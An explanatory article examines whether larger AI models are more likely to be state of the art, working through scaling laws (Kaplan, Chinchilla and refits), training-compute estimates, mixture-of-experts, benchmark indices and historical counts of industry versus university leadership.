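# Whether bigger AI models are more likely to be the state of the art, and who can afford to build them

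## What "bigger" and "state of the art" mean

The size of an AI model usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), OpenAI's language models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Their results on standard tests improved as they grew. Larger models also tend to cost more to build. If larger models do get better results, the best models will come from whoever can pay for the largest ones, and a university or a small company has little chance of building one of them.

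Whether bigger models are more likely to be the state of the art depends a good deal on how both terms are defined. "Bigger" can refer to the number of parameters a model stores, the number it uses at any moment, the amount of computation used to train it, or the money its developer spent. "State of the art" can mean holding the record on one test or leading across many.

### Parameters, tokens and training

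A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about 0.7 of a word.

Inside the program, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of numbers, whose entries are the parameters. In the transformer, the standard design, the number of parameters is roughly 12 × the number of layers × the square of the list's length, so doubling the list's length quadruples the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count, and the model's error changed by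 only a few percent. That result makes it more reasonable to summarize a whole architecture by its parameter count.

Training starts with roughly random parameters. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, a stage called pre-training. They usually then train the model further on example answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. These later stages change the values of the parameters but not their number.

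### Total and active parameters

A "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so describing its size takes two numbers, the total parameters and those active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed both for DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was built on an earlier one, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token.

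DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the mechanism. Some blocks of the network consist of many small sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, the model computes an affinity score with each expert, selects the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. A few shared experts also process every token, while the experts that weren't selected do no computation for that token. A handful of experts could end up receiving all the tokens, so during training DeepSeek lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

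DeepSeek-R1 has about two-thirds more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, but only about one-eleventh as many active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines most of the arithmetic per token. The expense of running the model depends on both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts a mixture-of-experts model's running efficiency between that of a dense model with the same total and that of a dense model with the same active count.

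DeepSeek's work also gives an idea of how much scores can change while a model's size stays the same. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same paper, reports results for a sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose parameter count stayed constant throughout reinforcement learning. During that training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the finished model answered each question repeatedly and its most common answer was used, the score rose to 86.7%.

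### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. A simple rule gives a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active experts, since the others aren't used to process the token.

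*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a dense DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as the part that depends on the length of the text the model is reading. For Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. An error of an eighth doesn't matter when comparing models that differ by factors of ten. Estimates are much less certain when a developer publishes neither N nor D, because Epoch AI then has to work from things like the likely number of chips and weeks of training. It labels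 its figure for GPT-4 "speculative", which means the 90% range extends to about 31 times higher or lower.

Because C depends on the product of N and D, neither is a good guide to C alone. Training a dense model of Chinchilla's size on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, would take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times Chinchilla's compute. Erdil points out that Meta increased compute but not size between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Parameter count is an even weaker guide to compute when models are sparse. By the rule, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dense model with the same 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much for the same text.

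Models with different parameter counts can use the same amount of training compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but DeepMind trained both on the same compute budget.

### Benchmarks, records and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best published result at a given date, even if that result is poor. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, the state of the art was the leading model's score of 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

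By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the record, but its score depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The model is the same in both cases, so size doesn't explain the 37-point difference. A benchmark is "saturated" when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, along with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the model scored 98%.

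A record on one benchmark is also much easier to achieve than a lead across many. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra was ahead on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. It scored 33.2%, against 26.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). But the two models tied on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

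This happens because the Intelligence Index is a weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). GDP.pdf carries 5% of the weight, so a seven-point lead there adds about a third of a point on the index. ARC-AGI-3 is not one of the nine, so a perfect score on it adds nothing. The results also depend on how the weights are chosen. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed early results in which GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, after Artificial Analysis revised the index, GPT-6 Astra was six points ahead.

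The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets a statistical model do the weighting. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Every AI model gets a capability number, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them like this:

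expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the published scores, so a model gets a high ECI by doing well on tests where other models score poorly. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

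The ECI is useful for testing whether scale predicts results because it uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about compute. A correlation between the ECI and compute is therefore a real finding, unless the compute figures were estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimates compute this way for some models whose developers disclose little, and it warns researchers to exclude those figures from such studies.

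The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this is false in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and examined where its predictions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, do this more aggressively. That would make those models look better than they are in comparisons with closed ones.

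Leads on the index can also be small. In late 2025, the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's own scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was four or five months behind the first.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Bigger models are better" can mean any of these:

1. Models with more parameters get better results.
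2. Models with more training compute get better results.
3. Developers that spend more in total lead the frontier.

Until about 2022, the claims about parameters and compute were nearly the same because of how developers allocated compute. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In practice, most developers trained on around 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size. Compute was then roughly proportional to model size, because D was nearly fixed in C ≈ 6 × N × D.

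The table applies the rule to the large dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022, with DeepSeek-V3 added for contrast.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute by the rule (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 137 | 168 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 300 | 3.15 |
| Jurassic | 178 | 178 | 300 | 3.2 |
| Gopher | 280 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 |
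| MT-NLG | 530 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14,800 | 33 |

The five models from LaMDA to MT-NLG are in the same order whether ranked by size or by compute, so if the larger ones did better, you couldn't tell from these models alone whether parameters or compute made the difference. Chinchilla breaks the pattern, with the fewest total parameters in the table but more compute than every older model except MT-NLG. It did better than the four older models that DeepMind compared it with. One of those was MT-NLG, which had about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute, so the claim about compute has exceptions too, because results depend on how well a developer uses its compute as well as how much it has.

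After Chinchilla, other pressures further weakened the link between model size and compute. Erdil attributes much of this to the demand that followed ChatGPT. A developer that expects to run a model for millions of users saves money by making it smaller than the training formulas recommend and training it for longer. Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one, made small models better than their size would suggest. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer gave developers another reason to reduce the cost of each token. Many developers have also stopped publishing parameter counts, so testing the parameter claim requires estimates for some leading models. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

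Spending is a separate measure of size. DeepSeek's report prices the training of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says this excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is not the full cost of creating the model. Compute and cost also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply compute by 125 and cost by 43. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from chips doing about 49% more work per dollar each year.

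The spending claim is also about companies, and what one company pays for can end up in another company's model. DeepSeek trained the base of DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and says it did not deliberately include text from other AI models at that stage. But its researchers, Guo and colleagues, found that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and they accept that their model may have learned from those answers.

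## Scaling laws: experiments that vary size under controlled conditions

Comparing released models is a poor test of whether size matters, because two models from different companies usually differ in size, training text, design and engineering. Scaling experiments remove most of those differences. One group of researchers trains dozens or hundreds of models by the same recipe and varies only the number of parameters, the amount of text or the training compute. The researchers then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict how larger models would do.

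This design can show that size helps when other things are equal, but not which of two rival developers will lead. Rivals use different training recipes, and the constants in a scaling law hold only for the recipe used to estimate them.

Model performance is usually measured by loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. Lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%. Loss is closely related to benchmark scores. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, and found that the average result over a large set of benchmarks rose steadily as loss fell.

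### How fast size should grow with compute

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful, loss depended on the number of parameters N like this:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Under this formula, every doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The trend was very regular, but halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Larger models also needed less text to reach any given loss. The researchers advised spending extra compute mainly on size because, in their fitted relation, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. A developer who followed this advice would build a very large model and stop training it well before it stopped improving.

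Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best model size for a given compute budget in three ways. In one, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each, so larger models had to train on less text. At each budget an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. The best size grew with the compute budget C, roughly as C^0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. So a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

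The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 is easy to miss in a small experiment. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's relation gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained one model near each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. But extending both relations from there to the compute used for Gopher gives about 485 billion and 69 billion parameters.

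Researchers have since explained most of the disagreement between the two groups. One reason is the schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers normally reduce towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, so shorter runs ended before the final stage of small adjustments and looked worse than they should have. Hoffmann and colleagues think this is partly why the earlier advice favoured increasing model size.

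Another reason is that the two studies counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This hardly matters for a large model, but one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers and lists of 128 numbers, had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale and counted parameters Kaplan's way, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

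### The loss formula, worked for Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit one formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on limited text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. DeepMind's published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

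Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so they make a good worked example (the entries are rounded):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size (A/N^a) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text (B/D^b) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

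Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. Test results supported this prediction. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, the state of the art at the time, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection of tests. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also changed the method for adjusting the parameters and made small changes to the tokens and the mix of text. DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

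The published constants were slightly wrong because DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early, and rounding made the published numbers less accurate still. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper by converting the color of each dot into a loss. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla still has a lower predicted loss than Gopher (1.974 compared with 2.000), but the gap is less than half as large as before.

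The new constants also match DeepMind's own choices better. The old ones implied using about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The re-fitted formula also gives about 20, and at Chinchilla's compute it predicts the lowest loss at about 73 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind chose. A further re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found that the guidance still holds when the original method and data are perturbed.

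### Diminishing returns to size

The next table uses the re-fitted constants. In the middle column, only the model's size increases, while in the right-hand column the training text increases with it, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Predicted loss, 300 billion tokens | Predicted loss, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.306 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 2.110 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2.021 | 1.955 |
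| 1 trillion | 1.982 | 1.878 |
| 10 trillion | 1.964 | 1.844 |

With the text held at 300 billion tokens, the first tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 0.20 and the last by only 0.02. No model trained on that much text can get below 1.949, because making a model larger doesn't reduce the penalty for limited text. To match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and almost seven times Chinchilla's compute. Increasing the text along with the size lowers the loss much further, but each row of the right-hand column takes 100 times as much compute as the row above, and each step still reduces the loss by less than half as much as the one before.

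The last steps may still be worth paying for. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026 in predicted loss, but by 7.6 points on MMLU. In Sardana and colleagues' experiments, the same reduction in loss improved benchmark results more when the loss was already low. The lower rows are also far outside the data, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

Under the formula, model size should increase with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a dense model with a trillion parameters is unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 200 times what DeepMind used to train Gopher. A developer with less compute would get a better model by building a smaller one.

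### Why heavy use favors smaller models

Hoffmann and colleagues counted only training compute, but a company that sells access to its model also pays for the compute each answer uses. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has used about as much compute as training it.

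Sardana and colleagues looked for the model size that reaches a given loss with the least total compute, counting both training and use. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla formula, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Running that model would take 2 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. Running a 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 × 10²². The smaller model needs extra training text to become as good, but that takes much less compute than the 2.4 × 10²² FLOP it saves in use, so total compute falls by 17%. The saving grows with more use. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%.

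Developers call this overtraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han say that frontier models are now overtrained by up to a factor of 100.

Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling, though more slowly than the usual formula predicts. Formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the savings above may be somewhat optimistic.

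Letting a model try each problem many times favours small models even more. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the compute available for answering as well as for training. With the compute needed for one pass through a model of Chinchilla's size, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once. The researchers fitted this trade-off to 106 models on eight simple tasks and found that the best models were much smaller, and trained on much more data for their size, than Chinchilla's formula recommends. New models they trained in the range their fit recommended did better than the Chinchilla-style ones.

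I would not lean on the exact sizes, since all 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters.

The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is right. That assumption is reasonable for computer code with good tests, but much less so for an essay.

### What sparsity adds

A developer can add parameters to a mixture-of-experts model without adding compute, by giving it more experts. This makes it possible to test whether parameters are useful on their own.

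Bigger models are more likely to be the state of the art, up to a point. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at several compute budgets and varied the share of experts that stay inactive for each token. At every budget, the sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters. The extra experts gave them more capacity, and because they used less compute per token, they could be trained on more text within the same budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same trends in loss, total parameters and active parameters at five budgets.

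But for any given sparsity there is a best total size, and a model beyond it is trained on too little text. If memory restricts the total size, very high sparsity leaves too few active parameters. Loss can also overstate a sparse model's ability. When Abnar and colleagues compared models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. Letting them write out their reasoning helped. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites similar results, in which extra experts helped most on tasks that depend on memorized facts, while gains on complex reasoning leveled off.

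Some evidence suggests that more parameters give better results even at equal compute, but this applies mainly to total parameters. The same experiments suggest that more active parameters give worse results at equal compute.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these laws describe pre-training. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the improvement in leading models, and its scaling laws are newer and less settled.

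Larger models seem to benefit more from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes experiments on mathematical reasoning with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, larger models generally did better, but the advantage leveled off among the largest. The 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one, because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute. The comparison also leaves out the cost of pre-training, which is higher for larger models.

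The curve also has a different shape in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), where the share of problems a model solves rises with compute in an S-shape towards a ceiling. Choices in the training method can change that ceiling, so two developers who start with the same model and use the same compute could end up with models that solve quite different shares of problems.

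The most careful test of prediction comes from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels for each attempt. They measured a network's size by the arithmetic it does per frame, and found that the best size grows with compute, C, as C^0.44 in one game and C^0.43 in the other. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times as large, a little below the Chinchilla figure. After checking their predictions on runs with ten times the compute, they used the formulas to configure a still larger run, which set a new record of 54.0% on Craftax.

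That links scale to the state of the art about as directly as an experiment can, but the evidence comes from one algorithm and two games. Even there, the best network got smaller as compute grew over part of the range in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

### Improvements that work better at large scale

A scaling law holds the recipe fixed, but developers keep improving their recipes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the most important improvements haven't helped all developers equally, so a small laboratory that adopts them may still fall further behind the large ones.

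They measured each improvement by how many times less compute it needs to reach the same loss. Most, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters, cut compute by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale. Two changes saved more at larger scales. One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The other was the move from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, which saves more as compute grows because Kaplan's relation makes models increasingly oversized.

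Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6, which multiply to a total gain of roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, make up 88% of the total. The often-quoted figure of 91% comes from the first version of this MIT FutureTech study, which extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, estimated at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole period's progress may have brought a gain of only about 20 times.

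The extrapolation is long, since the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than tuning transformers, so the LSTM may look worse than it would with better tuning. Experiments this small still have some value. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, but concluded that extrapolating them takes care.

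Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training text, which may matter more for recent years than anything on their list. Patel and Han combined each year's public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM. Their result is more encouraging for small developers, who can download the same public text as everyone else. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity for mediocre text as well.

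Gains this large are why scaling laws can't be used to predict which of two rivals will build the better model. Patel and Han found that switching from the training recipe and text of 2019 to those of 2025 was equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute. A developer that far ahead in method could match a rival with 15 times its compute, and neither company could have predicted this from its own scaling law.

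Large developers also have an advantage in finding such methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. A laboratory that can afford only small runs may therefore reject a method that would work better at large scale.

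## Historical counts: who built the largest models and who held the records

Researchers have studied which developers built the largest models, and whether the same ones held the records, by sorting published models according to whether their builders worked for companies, universities or both. Scaling laws don't provide this history. By these counts, companies overtook universities on both size and records during the 2010s. The counts are less conclusive than they seem on the separate question of whether a bigger model is more likely to be the state of the art.

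### Companies overtake universities

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a count in the journal *Science*. MIT IDE, the research group where Ahmed and Thompson worked, summarizes it in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. According to that summary, companies increasingly dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs, and have gained influence over its papers, leading models and benchmarks.

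Ahmed and colleagues looked at the ten AI models with the most parameters in each year. Companies built 11% of them in 2010 and 96% in 2021. (Both figures are three-year averages.) On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, company models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as university models, though a few giant models could account for much of that difference. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew far less, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

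The researchers tracked who held the record on 20 benchmarks, covering tasks such as translation, object detection, robotics and common-sense reasoning. Companies, alone or together with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. In sentiment analysis, judging the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017 and never after 2020. These percentages are shares of time, so a model that leads for three years counts for more than several that each lead for a month.

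The same three researchers give figures that look different in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, where companies led 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022, again on 20 benchmarks and counting joint work with universities. These figures are for single years, while the *Science* figures pool several. If the earlier pool covers 2013 to 2016 and each year counts equally, a 26% share in 2013 and a 62% share overall mean that companies led about 74% of the time from 2014 to 2016. Most of the change would then have come before 2017, when language models were still tiny by today's standards.

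The companies that built the largest models also changed. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) ranked companies by training compute instead of parameters. Google's laboratories led for much of the 2010s, and the compute used in Google's largest announced training run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years. OpenAI, founded in 2015, caught up and then took the record with GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic emerged in 2021, and two years later the compute for its Claude 2 was within a factor of about five of GPT-4's. Meta, a much older and larger company, never led on this measure. It came closest in May 2022, with about one-sixth of the leader's compute.

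The *Science* article shows that companies built the largest models and that companies held the records, but not that the record-holders were the largest models. A company might publish one very large model and set its records with a smaller one. The researchers also use parameter count as a proxy for a model's capability. That may be reasonable in a study of who has influence over AI, but it can't serve as evidence that larger models are more likely to be state of the art, because it assumes that larger models are more capable.

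### Sizes and records in the same data

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, came closer to combining the counts of who built the largest models and who held the records. They recorded the parameter count of 173 notable language and vision models, nearly 80% of them from the most recent decade, and the kind of team that built each one.

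Around 2012, when deep learning was taking off, universities still produced most of the leading models, and most of those had fewer than a billion parameters. Google's large version of Word2Vec, a program that turns words into lists of numbers, already had 6.92 billion in 2013. By 2022 the count was 25 leading models from companies and 2 from universities. University teams built the larger models before 2010, and company and joint teams built them afterwards, so the lead in size shifted from universities at roughly the same time as the lead in results.

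I would not call all 25 of those company models record-setters, even though the paper does. According to its results section, every model met four conditions: at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance by researchers, state-of-the-art performance on release, and use in large projects. According to its methods section, a model needed to meet only one of them. The looser version is more believable, since few papers from 2022 could have collected 1,000 citations by the time the list ended that year. Some of the 25 may therefore have been famous or widely used without holding a record.

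The second half of the study covers research papers, where universities do better. Liang and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by the combination of sources it cites. For every pair of conferences or journals in its reference list, they calculated how often the two appear together compared with chance. A paper counts as novel if its most unusual pairs are very rare. One of their examples applies Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays, fields that are rarely combined.

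In 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the median company paper. Across about 205,000 papers, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority. But company papers published in 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be among the most-cited 10%. Joint university and company teams did best on citations, but their papers were less novel than those from universities alone.

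Unusual citations are a crude measure of originality, as Liang and colleagues partly acknowledge, and a paper can combine unusual sources without producing anything useful. But the result does show why counting records is a poor way to judge who contributes to AI, since a university can have an important idea but lack the computers to set a record with it.

### Two different probabilities

Even if 90% of record-holders are large models, a large model may still be unlikely to set a record, and may be no more likely to set one than a small model. The table shows two hypothetical research fields, each with 1,000 models and 20 records.

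| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Large models built | 200 | 950 |
| Small models built | 800 | 50 |
| Records set by large models | 18 | 18 |
| Records set by small models | 2 | 2 |
| Share of record-holders that are large | 90% | 90% |
| Share of large models that set a record | 9% | 1.9% |
| Share of small models that set a record | 0.25% | 4% |

In Field A a large model is 36 times as likely as a small one to set a record, though 91% of large models never set one. In Field B a large model is less than half as likely as a small one to set a record, and large models hold most of the records only because almost everyone builds large models. Someone who looked only at the record-holders couldn't tell the two fields apart.

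The historical studies mostly supply the 90% figure. Calculating the two rows below it would require knowing how many large and small models people built in total, including the ones that did badly, and nobody has a complete list of those.

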